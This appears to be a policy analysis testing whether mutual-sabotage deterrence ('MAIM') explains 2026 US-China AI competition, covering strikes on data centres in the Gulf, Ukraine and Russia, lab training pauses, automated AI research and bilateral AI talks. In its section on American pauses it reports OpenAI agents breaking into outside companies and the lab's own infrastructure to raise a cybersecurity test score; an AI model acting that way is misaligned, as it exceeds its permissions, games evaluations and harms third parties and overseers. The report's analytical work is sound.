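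Iranian state television said the purpose of the attacks was to highlight "the role of these centers in supporting the enemy’s military and intelligence activities", according to The Intercept (2026). The claim had some basis. Fortune (2026) notes that some Pentagon networks run on commercial cloud infrastructure, and that American forces reportedly used Anthropic's Claude, which runs on Amazon's cloud, to assess intelligence and identify targets during the strikes on Iran. But legal researchers quoted by Georgia Tech pointed out that Washington requires cloud companies to keep military data in the United States or on American bases unless an exception is authorised. An Air Force contractor told DefenseScoop that Amazon keeps its sensitive government work in the United States. Iran may well have hit computers that had little to do with the strikes against it.

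On 11 March the Iranian news agency Tasnim listed dozens of facilities in the region, including Microsoft and Google data centres, as "Enemy Technology Infrastructure". On 31 March the Revolutionary Guards warned that 18 American companies in the Gulf would be "legitimate targets", Simanjuntak reports for the Asia Society. Iran also threatened Stargate UAE, an AI campus in Abu Dhabi linked to OpenAI. In July the Guards said they had destroyed Amazon's data centre in Bahrain, but Amazon had not confirmed this by October, according to Flora's *Data center, non solo energia e acqua*.

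Iran suffered similar attacks. On 11 March a missile, apparently American or Israeli, hit a Tehran data centre belonging to the state-run Bank Sepah, according to Georgia Tech. A bank's data centre is an unlikely target for anyone trying to prevent superintelligence. Pulse's *The Iran War Is Bringing a New Target Into Focus* cites the group Holistic Resilience, which counted at least two data centres hit in Tehran. Goldman's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* describes an American strike on an Iranian data centre as a response to Iran's own attacks.

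### Russia's September campaign in Kyiv

Russia destroyed a Ukrainian government backup data centre in February 2022, but its attacks became systematic in September 2026. RTVI's *«Скорбная Data»* reports that the first target of the September attacks was BeMobile, a commercial site in Kyiv with room for up to 400 server racks. Its customers moved most of their services to backup sites. On 20 September, after reports that the damage had been dealt with, Russia's defence ministry announced a second strike on the site.

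The later strikes did more harm:

- On 23 September Russia hit the New Telco and United DC sites, and about 100,000 households had trouble with their connections.
- On 24 September it hit Kyivstar and Parkovyi, which RTVI describes as reputedly the country's largest data centre.
- On 25 September it hit Datagroup and Cosmonova. Cosmonova's site took a second hit after the morning strike, and the company said it would not reopen.
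- On 27 September the ministry announced strikes on the data centres of Vodafone and Omega Telecom.

Moscow said the sites provided communications and computing power to Ukraine's armed forces, and that Ukrainian military intelligence used the Datagroup site. Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, replied that the sites were civilian infrastructure and carried missile alerts. One of the Russian attacks killed four people in the area, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia bombs Ukrainian data centers in latest escalation*. Russia's defence ministry published a photograph of a drone with "digital detox" written on it, which suggests it wanted ordinary Ukrainians to notice.

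Preparation greatly reduced the disruption to customers. The hosting company MiroHost lost its Kyiv data centre completely, but only about one in 20 of its customers was affected, because it had reserved enough capacity in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia. This account comes from a *Scientific American* article by Chris Stokel-Walker, as reported by Interfax-Ukraine (2026).

### Yandex and Sberbank

Ukraine answered in October with long-range drones. It concentrated on Yandex, which provides Russians with search, taxis, payments, maps and cloud computing. According to The New Indian Express' *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services*, the drones hit Yandex data centres in Sasovo on 8 October, Kaluga on 9 October and Vladimir on 11 October. They then hit a Sberbank site in Balakovo on 14 October and a site serving the social network VKontakte in St Petersburg on 18 October.

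Yandex had rehearsed losing one of its six data centres, but not three within four days. Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026) reports that operations stopped at Sasovo and Vladimir, and that several modules failed at Kaluga. Payments, online orders and taxi rides broke down across the country. Yandex restored most of its main cloud services within days by using other sites. By 10 November it had recovered 97.16% of the affected customer data in its cloud. The other 2.84% was permanently lost because the equipment was too badly damaged and those customers had no backups on the platform, according to Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026).

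The October targets had held about 11% of Russia's data centre capacity. The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) cites a report in the newspaper Kommersant that full repairs could take up to six months. At the industry's global growth rate, replacing the entire 11% would take only about six weeks, and the drones probably destroyed less than that. Russia can't grow that fast because it has to import most of the equipment, which sanctions and a worldwide chip shortage make harder. China would probably find it easier to rebuild, since it can make some of its own chips.

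### What happened to the supercomputers

The Yandex strikes come closer to an attack on frontier AI than anything else in 2026. Yandex kept two of its three supercomputers, Chervonenkis and Lyapunov, at Sasovo and the third, Galushkin, at Vladimir. It had used the two at Sasovo to train models including YandexGPT. Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's Yandex data centers housing two top supercomputers* calls YandexGPT Russia's leading large language model.

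In Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex's data centers could set back Russia's AI development* (2026), a republished article, outside specialists said that fire and smoke had probably seriously damaged all three machines. The cooling systems draw in outside air, so soot could have reached the electronics. Cleaning might take months, and replacing ruined Nvidia chips might take years.

Eleven days later Yandex announced that none of the three was damaged and that it had moved them to safer places, according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026). The company has an interest in denying damage, but it also knows more about what happened inside the buildings than the specialists, who were working from outside. Even by its own account, the machines were still offline on 26 October, 18 days after the first strike. Yandex planned to use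 them to train language models again once they were running.

Yandex's three supercomputers are tiny compared with the sites that MAIM is about. TechRadar's *Yandex users may have lost their data for good following Ukraine strikes* gives their peak speeds, which add up to about 70 petaflops (70 quadrillion calculations a second). They use Nvidia's A100 chips, which each peak at 19.5 teraflops for this kind of calculation, so 70 petaflops takes about 3,600 of them. An H100 is roughly three times as fast at AI work, so the supercomputers are equivalent to about 1,200 H100s, or about one megawatt of computing equipment at SpaceXAI's Colossus 2.

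Martin therefore expects the strikes to have minimal effect on the global AI race. He cites an estimate that Russia is three to five years behind the leaders, and thinks the attacks will probably set it back further.

### Why these were not maiming attacks

None of the attackers said that it wanted to set back an AI project.

| Attack | Reason given | Threat or condition | Reported effect on AI development |
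|---|---|---|---|
| Iran on Amazon, March | The sites' support for enemy forces | Lists of further targets afterwards; in October, a threat to strike if fighting resumed | Stargate UAE under review |
| United States or Israel on Tehran, March | Response to Iran's strikes, by Goldman's account | None reported | None reported |
| Russia on Kyiv, September | Ukrainian forces' use of the sites | None reported | None reported |
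| Ukraine on Yandex and Sberbank, October | Response to Russia's strikes | Zelensky's statement that Ukraine always responds in kind | Supercomputers offline for over two weeks |

Ukraine's attacks come closest to sabotage of AI development, but President Volodymyr Zelensky presented them as an answer to Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centres. A senior official anonymously told Politico that Ukraine wanted to show Russia it could do the same, according to Antena 3's *De ce atacurile ucrainene asupra centrelor de date reprezintă o problemă gravă*. Politico also reports that Ukraine aimed to disrupt Russian military planning and communications. At Sasovo it was briefly unclear whether the drones were meant for Yandex, because its data centre occupies former premises of a machine-tool factory that supplies defence firms. The strikes on Kaluga and Vladimir within three days make it unlikely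 that Ukraine hit Yandex by accident. But if Ukraine had mainly wanted to stop Yandex from training models, it would have had little reason to hit Kaluga, where none of the supercomputers stood, or a social network's servers.

The Sberbank strike is harder to classify. The New Indian Express calls the site an AI hub, but Sberbank was still building it, according to UA.News' *The NYT reported on a new front in the economic war*, which summarises The New York Times. A company representative said the attack did not affect its operations. Destroying an unfinished data centre takes away computing that the owner would have had later, as a preventive attack would, but does not disrupt current payments or military communications. Still, armies at war also bomb half-built factories, and Ukraine did not offer to spare the site if Russia limited its AI work.

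Iran's October warning has the form of a deterrent threat. The country's security chief threatened to attack data centres and the undersea cables that connect them if fighting resumed. The Americans could avoid an attack by keeping the peace, and the capability of the AI they built, including any trained in Abu Dhabi, would have made no difference.

Even so, Iran's attacks may have changed plans for Stargate UAE, an AI project first conceived as a campus of ten square miles. The Council on Foreign Relations says the project is reportedly under review, citing a September Reuters report that the UAE was revising its plans after the attacks. If so, fear of drones can affect where companies build AI data centres, which counts in MAIM's favour. But a company that gives up on Abu Dhabi can buy the same chips for a site in Texas, so Iran could make one location unattractive without making its enemies'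 AI any less capable.

### Exposed but not deterred

The war in Ukraine is also evidence against MAIM, because mutual vulnerability did not restrain Russia. Russia began the systematic strikes in September even though it had at least as much to lose as Ukraine. Its own data centres were easy targets, since Yandex had concentrated a large share of the country's digital services in a few buildings and Russia lacked the air defences to cover them all. Ukraine had already set fire to oil refineries deep inside Russia. It had also placed critical data on servers in allied countries, whereas Russia requires companies to keep theirs at home.

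Russia may have thought that Ukraine would eventually attack its data centres anyway, or that the losses would be bearable. Ukraine also does not seem to have warned that it would answer an attack on its servers with one on Russia's, so proponents of MAIM can fairly blame the lack of a threat. That supports the signalling that *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends. But anyone who infers from exposed data centres that the United States and China must already be holding back has to explain why exposure didn't deter Russia.

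The same war offers some support for another part of the theory. Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, destroyed valuable computing equipment inside Russia, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. Iran hit American-owned data centres, though only in third countries. Attacking a nuclear power's computers evidently doesn't have to lead to nuclear war, so the probability *w* in the calculation about preventive attack may be lower than the most alarmed critics assume.

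But it may not be much lower for the United States and China. By October 2026 Russia's refineries and warehouses had been under attack for years, so data centres were just another target in a war that both sides were already fighting as hard as they could, whereas an American missile in Inner Mongolia would start a war. The decision that matters for MAIM is whether a rival's AI is dangerous enough to justify breaking the peace, and none of the governments that bombed data centres in 2026 had to make it.

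The attacks show that states will hit commercial computing sites in wartime, and that a drone with a fairly light load of explosives can put a large one out of service for months. But Ukraine's drones flew from a neighbouring country, whereas China would have to launch its own from a ship or from inside the United States.

### Data centres in the law of war

International humanitarian law protects civilian buildings unless they become military objectives. Under Article 52 of the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a building is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage.

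Kubo Mačák, an expert in international law, told Politico that a data centre might qualify as a lawful military target if it stored military intelligence or ran AI tools for the armed forces. Hosting propaganda accounts would not be enough, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex data centers caused disruptions in Russia*. Joseph Jarnecki of RUSI thinks the strikes probably broke the law and worries about the precedent, since so many people now depend on digital services.

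One building can hold an army's files, a bank's accounts and a hospital's records. Flora quotes an analysis by Luke Moffett and Alannah Travers, who argue that this mixture may make any attack on a data centre indiscriminate, because a missile can't hit only the army's servers. They call Iran's strikes on Amazon probable war crimes, but concede that too few facts are public to be certain. SMEX, a digital rights group, takes the broadest position, arguing that data centres should not count as lawful targets and that operators should take precautions to keep them from becoming lawful targets. Mehr News (2026), an Iranian agency, applies the same legal tests and concludes that Iran acted lawfully, because the sites supported American operations. Any attacker can make a similar claim, since outsiders rarely know what the servers were used for.

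These rules suit MAIM badly. A data centre that helps an army choose its targets is much easier to justify attacking than one training next year's model, which is the one a worried rival would want to stop. Lawyers read "purpose" to include intended future use, so an attacker with good evidence of military plans for the new model would have an argument. But the military advantage from the attack has to be definite, and what an unfinished system might do is mostly guesswork. All of this assumes that a war is under way. In peacetime, the attacker would first have to justify using force at all.

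### What analysts concluded for American sites

American analysts quickly saw that the attacks mattered for the United States. In April, Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026) observed that data centres are protected against intruders but not against drones and missiles, and that an enemy could hold them hostage. In June, Kollars (2026), in *Data Center Warfare*, predicted that enormous AI campuses would become high-value targets and that new clusters of data centres could change defence planning, particularly in the Indo-Pacific. A war between the United States and China would most likely take place in that region. Both pieces are about wartime enemies, and neither argument depends on the prospect of superintelligence.

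The proposed defences are modest. Peter Judge of the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, suggests screens around generators and ventilation units, and netting to obstruct aerial reconnaissance. Radar, cameras and radio sensors could detect an approaching drone, but aviation law generally forbids data centre operators to jam it or shoot it down without official permission. Some newer drones also don't use radio control.

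Companies under attack have gone further. Yandex moved its supercomputers, opened another cloud zone at a separate location and turned on backups by default for new virtual machines. Ukraine is moving some of its digital infrastructure underground. Some Russian firms have reportedly begun moving their operations abroad, and interest in Kazakh data centres has risen. A cloud business can relocate fairly easily, because its customers mostly need their data and a modest number of servers. A secret project to build superintelligence could copy its model to a safe place just as easily, but it would struggle to find a million spare chips. Its government would also be unlikely to want to rent them from a foreign provider.

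In *Targeting Data Centers As An Effective Tool Of War*, the historian Phillips O'Brien expects data centres to "almost certainly" come under attack in conflicts short of war as governments learn how important they are (OBrien, 2026). This is the prediction that would matter most for MAIM, and he may be right, particularly about covert sabotage. But he was drawing on Ukraine's strikes on Yandex, and every government that bombed data centres in 2026 was already fighting the country it hit or that country's allies.

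## Has either country held back its AI development for fear of attack?

If MAIM already restrained the United States and China, someone in at least one of the two countries would be doing less AI development than they otherwise would. Companies in both countries kept adding computing power and releasing better models throughout 2025 and 2026. But OpenAI and Anthropic also paused or delayed work on their most capable systems, which looks more like restraint, and both companies explained why.

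### Money, chips and new models

AI companies worldwide now install about six times as much computing power each quarter as they did two years ago, based on Epoch AI's estimate of the growth rate.

They have also promised to spend much more. Anthropic has committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator thezvi's close reading of the prospectus that the company filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. That is about 12 years of revenue at the rate of its third quarter, when revenue was $16.8 billion.

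In the same prospectus, Anthropic described weaknesses that MAIM relies on. Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές* reports that the company warned that its other sites might not make up for the loss of a large one, and that Chinese threats to Taiwan could interrupt the supply of chips. The warnings show that Anthropic knew it was exposed and made the commitments anyway. They don't prove that anyone there expects an attack, because companies put almost every danger they can think of into such documents.

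New models came quickly too. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four Gemini 4 models from Google between mid-October and 18 November. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more models in November. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Its researchers attributed much of the increase to help from AI, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report.

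Chinese developers are also moving fast. DeepSeek said its V4 model was three to six months behind the leading models when it was released, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. Z.AI and Moonshot expect delays to their next releases, but they blame American restrictions on computing and copying. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. A shortage of chips and Beijing's preference for applying AI would be enough to explain this, even if deterrence played no part.

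Spending is fairly weak evidence against MAIM. A data centre that can train a frontier model can also serve paying customers, so a company that expected sabotage of any bid for dominance might still buy the same chips. Automated AI research is a better test, because Hendrycks and colleagues single it out as the thing to deter.

### How much of AI research is automated

An intelligence recursion requires fully autonomous AI research, and OpenAI publicly reports how close it is to that point. In *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

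AI agents, which work through tasks by themselves, already do much of the routine work at OpenAI. They write code, monitor training runs and fix faults in the research infrastructure. By mid-August they were working 3.1 days for every day the research staff worked, or about three-quarters of the total working time. Working time is a poor measure of their contribution, though, since an agent can spend a day on something useless.

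*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) provides a more informative measure. In October, OpenAI's agents, working without help, completed an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Their success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models.

A 46% success rate is far from autonomy, because research involves many steps that depend on one another. If agents had to complete five such tasks in a row, each with an independent 46% chance of success, they would complete all five unaided about once in 50 attempts. According to the September post, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. People also still choose research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale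 up, pause or release a system.

OpenAI has therefore not begun a recursion as Hendrycks and Khoja define it. Its goal for 2028 wouldn't quite amount to one either, because the company wants the automated researcher to work under human supervision. It says it doesn't yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, and that getting there fast isn't necessarily desirable. But supervision is a matter of degree. If agents proposed a thousand changes a day and an employee approved them all, barely checking them, a rival government could consider the work a recursion even if OpenAI called it supervised.

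Other American developers are moving in the same direction. Freedom Bunker reports that Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges into its systems, and Google's Logan Kilpatrick said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. thezvi interprets Anthropic's prospectus as saying that self-improvement is its core business plan and that it will lose to its rivals without it. This is hard to reconcile with deterrence, because a firm that expected China to sabotage any project close to recursive self-improvement would be unlikely to tell investors that its future depended on reaching that point.

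Chinese officials had a good opportunity to object to automated AI research. On 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. He said this was starting to happen across the industry. China's Foreign Ministry complained about fear-mongering, but CBS News links that complaint to his call for democracies to keep their AI lead as large as possible, rather than to anything he wrote about automated research.

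Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published his list of six AI risks a week after OpenAI announced its target date for automated research, and Chinese press accounts of the list don't mention automated research. American companies announced that they were approaching the main red line in *Superintelligence Strategy*, while two of the Chinese bodies most likely to care discussed other subjects in public. Chinese diplomats may have raised automated research in private.

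### Why American companies paused

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the cloud company Modal Labs while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman said the incident forced OpenAI to pause training. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. For two weeks, it also stopped reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, on the latest models it planned to release.

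On 7 August, OpenAI limited work on its Astra model because of preliminary evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the next week, the computing that researchers devoted to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but extra work on other models offset about 85% of that drop. A Chinese analyst studying satellite images of the cooling towers would therefore probably not have noticed the change.

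OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models again in September. On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining (the first stage of training) for its next model from November to January. It also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until it could better detect misuse. At about the same time, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed a longer-term restraint, in which developers would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human intelligence and demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one.

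| Step | Reason given | Foreign threat mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training pause, July–August | Its own agents had broken into computers | None |
| OpenAI's pause in training and evaluation, September | Safety and security work | None |
| Anthropic's delay of pretraining, November–January | Security of the model's weights; alignment | Theft, possibly by a foreign state |
| Anthropic's hold on general releases, November | Poor detection of misuse | None |
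| OpenAI's proposed limits, November | Keeping people in control | None |

Neither company gave foreign sabotage as a reason, though Anthropic's delay comes closest. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in its October prospectus, saying it wanted to strengthen its protection against theft of the weights. The prospectus also lists nation-states among those who might try to break in, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

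Fear of foreign spies may therefore have helped slow an American training run by six weeks, and defenders of MAIM can fairly cite the delay. But Anthropic was worried that someone would copy its model rather than sabotage it. It improved its security so that it could go ahead, whereas a deterred developer would have cancelled the project or scaled it back.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) treats hostile governments mainly as a reason to limit how much AI development slows down. It rejects a full pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Under MAIM, fear of a rival's reaction should instead make the leading country slow down.

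He does want to prevent a full recursion, which he calls "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do". As an experiment, Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on more capable ones, and he wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. If Congress agreed, American law would restrain the activity that MAIM is supposed to deter, but the motive would be fear of losing control of the technology rather than fear of Chinese sabotage.

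The Anthropic delay may have little effect. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But in December 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Outsiders also can't easily verify the delay. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside the company had seen the original November date or will see when pretraining starts.

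Beijing has shown little interest in a similar slowdown. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, told CBS News that China's government regards calls for one as an American effort to assert technological dominance. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, doubts that a coordinated slowdown is the right way to engage Chinese companies and officials. She would start with practical matters, such as sharing good cybersecurity practices.

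Her suggestion is compatible with what Matt Sheehan, also of Carnegie, calls "AI safety in parallel", in which each country would keep advancing the technology and reduce the risks for the sake of its own security, whatever the other did. The American pauses resemble this more than deterrence. OpenAI and Anthropic acted because of problems with their own systems and asked China for nothing in return.

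### Where the data centres are and who may look inside

A government that expected a rival to sabotage its AI projects, and accepted this as part of a stable balance, would want its biggest data centres far from homes so that an attack killed few people. It would avoid fortifying them, because the rival might think it was preparing to seek dominance. It would also let the rival inspect them.

The biggest American sites are not especially remote. Colossus 2 is in Memphis and Meta's Prometheus is in a suburb of Columbus, so a missile aimed at either could kill bystanders. Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is more remote, but the region's cheap electricity and cold air are reason enough to build data centres there.

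Most commercial data centres lack protection against missiles and drones, apparently to save money. Armouring a building is expensive and slow, and until 2026 companies had little reason to think that anyone would bomb one. The lack of protection is roughly what Hendrycks and Khoja recommend, since they advise states to avoid hardening that rivals could see as "a drastic escalation". But it counts as restraint only if a site's owner considered protecting it and decided that doing so would alarm the other side.

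OpenAI and Anthropic are both improving their digital security, which runs against the advice to keep AI projects vulnerable to sabotage. Protecting a model's weights from theft also makes it harder for a saboteur to tamper with the model. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a state which hardens its AI development and dismisses demands for transparency and negotiation gives its rivals ample confirmation of "belligerent intentions". They would presumably not apply this to routine protection against theft. Still, Anthropic publicly announced that it was delaying a frontier model to make it more secure, and it evidently did not expect the announcement to alarm Beijing.

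Some outsiders now look inside American laboratories. Anthropic has given METR's staff what it calls employee-like access, and OpenAI has made a similar commitment. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi complains that neither company has fully delivered it. Amodei compares these evaluators, who check whether a company keeps its safety promises, to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. The companies chose the evaluators and no Chinese inspector is among them, so the arrangement gives Beijing no right to verify anything.

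Beijing can learn some things about American AI progress from public reports that it would otherwise need spies to discover. METR published its estimate of how much Anthropic's progress has sped up, and OpenAI plans to keep reporting how much of its research it has automated. This openness slightly weakens the objection that nobody could see a recursion coming, and defenders of MAIM can welcome it because the theory recommends transparency. But OpenAI says it publishes its figures to support informed debate. If it feared that China would attack a project nearing recursion, it would have a strong reason to keep them secret.

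### Proposals to ride out an attack

Analysts at RAND want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disable. Mazarr calls his version Resilient Equilibrium. He wants Washington and Beijing to formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Because promises alone would not be enough, the United States would also gather better intelligence on Chinese progress and invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind. Above all, it would become more resilient by hiding, dispersing and hardening AI infrastructure, protecting other critical infrastructure, and planning how to operate when systems fail.

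Mazarr thinks MAIM reverses the logic of mutual assured destruction (MAD), because it relies on a standing threat of first strikes for stability, whereas MAD discouraged them. He would rather reproduce the Cold War arrangement, so that no country could expect to attack American AI and go unpunished.

Frelinger and Mueller also emphasize resilience but say less about diplomacy, at least in summary. Under their AGI Rideout strategy, the United States would prepare to survive whatever path the technology took, partly by developing ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons. The strategy does not aim to win the race or slow it down. They want to deter wars that AI makes more likely and to keep American progress from being interrupted, which is almost the opposite of leaving projects open to sabotage.

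These proposals complicate the search for evidence, because preparing for an attack has different implications under MAD and MAIM. Hiding missiles in submarines strengthened MAD. Dispersing data centres would show that Washington took sabotage seriously, but it would also weaken MAIM. A government that believed in the threat might therefore respond by reducing its exposure to it. Both papers only make recommendations, and most of the industry is still about as exposed as its commercial choices have left it.

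### If the bid for dominance has not begun

Defenders of MAIM can accept nearly all of this and reply that no state has openly bid for dominance. Today's companies sell products, people still direct their research, and the automated researcher is more than a year away. On this view, China has had nothing to punish, so the calm of 2026 is what one would expect.

Rendall and colleagues give some support to this reply. They doubt that either country would go to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looked harmless, and they think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction without concrete evidence of it. But they think a state might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, rather than let a rival gain a decisive advantage. They consider this especially likely if the rival's leading AIs were evidently improving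 themselves at an explosive rate. The threat of attack could then be real even though nobody has yet had a reason to make it.

The answer depends on what counts as a bid for dominance. If Washington's aim of keeping as large a lead as possible counts, that bid has been under way for years and the prospect of sabotage has not stopped it. If only a full recursion counts, MAIM has not yet been tested. MAIM's defenders can reasonably choose the narrower definition, but then they can't credit deterrence for the absence of recursions, because nobody yet has the technology to start one.

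Deterrence should also start to work before the final step. A government that expected sabotage would have doubts while its companies were still planning and funding the project. The US government, for example, might ask OpenAI to drop its target date, or at least stop advertising it. But the American pauses came from the companies, and Trump publicly dismissed the case for slowing down.

Hendrycks and Khoja offer a comparison in which the absence of attacks does count as evidence of deterrence. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid. This doesn't prove that the warning worked, since a peacetime rival may have little to gain from a blackout. But the United States has at least made a threat, and the Chinese hackers it accuses of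 hiding in its utilities' networks appear to have the access and patience to test it. By contrast, nobody has publicly threatened to attack a recursion, and nobody is yet able to start one.

The reply therefore turns MAIM from a description of the present into a forecast. If MAIM predicts rapid growth, openly announced plans for automated research and no threats until a recursion begins, it predicts the same things as the view that no deterrence exists. In that case, the record so far can't refute MAIM, but it also can't support the claim that MAIM already describes US-China competition.

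Defenders of MAIM could make the claim testable again by saying in advance what should happen as OpenAI's target date of March 2028 approaches. Otherwise, they can always say that the real bid for dominance is still to come. If American companies hand more and more research decisions to their AI agents while Beijing issues no warning and Washington never asks them to stop, that would count heavily against MAIM. If the White House told OpenAI to keep people in charge because China had threatened the company's data centres, that would be the first clear case of the theory at work.

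## Have the two governments agreed on red lines or on how to respond to a crossing?

Washington and Beijing have agreed that people should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and that they should be able to alert each other to serious AI incidents. They have not publicly agreed on any limit on AI development, or on what one country may do if the other goes too far. Their talks still matter for MAIM because its defenders expected this kind of diplomacy to produce red lines. The commenter who answered Wildeford and Delaney wrote that states could clarify their red lines over time through official and unofficial talks and confidence-building measures.

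### Geneva and Lima, 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, reported that the talks produced very limited consensus and no agreement.

Presidents Biden and Xi made more progress in Lima on 16 November 2024. The White House said they had "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and an official Chinese summary echoed the point, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) notes that China had never said this before. The White House also said that both leaders wanted to develop military AI prudently and responsibly, which would rule out very little.

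The nuclear commitment covers only the decision to launch nuclear weapons. A country could build a superintelligence, or bomb its rival's data centres with conventional missiles, without breaking it. At most, the commitment makes sabotage slightly less dangerous, because a government that keeps it won't let software launch nuclear weapons in response to a cyberattack.

The Geneva channel didn't continue after the American administration changed, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. By mid-2026 the Lima statement was still the only concrete understanding on AI between the two governments.

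### Washington, September 2026

After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China's Foreign Ministry said that he and Xi had agreed to start a new dialogue on AI between their governments (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng discussed it in New York in September, just before Xi's state visit. Lonergan writes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) that the Americans proposed a way for each country to notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security. According to the news site Arab48, the risks Bessent had in mind included AI agents behaving uncontrollably and cyberattacks by non-state groups.

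After Xi's visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, each government published its own account of what they had agreed. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both accounts, and their AI passages are nearly identical. In both, the two countries agree to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

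The two governments differed on what to call the technology. The White House said that both sides had agreed to use Trump's term, "super intelligence", but the Chinese text still used "AI". China's Foreign Ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The Super Intelligence Dialogue, as Washington calls it, therefore covers AI in general, and neither government's description mentions AI that far exceeds human abilities.

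The summit also produced an agreement between the two armed forces to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication, prevention* (2026). It was the only crisis document the two sides spoke of signing, and the announcement did not link it to AI.

Nobody has explained publicly how the AI channel would work. Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to justify using it or what each side would tell the other. Two months later, the governments still had not said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

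Bessent gave the fullest account of the dialogue's purpose in a speech on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. That could help each country judge the other's systems, but only a little, because a country can explain how it tests its models without revealing the results.

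### Different accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the published accounts of what they said about AI don't match.

Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails", but did not describe them. He told Fox News that both countries wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but that he would not accept rules that destroyed trillions of dollars of value (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). In Shenzhen, he had said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

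Bessent was more specific, telling CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement.

The Chinese account used a much broader phrase. Xi said the two countries should work together against AI's safety risks and make sure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

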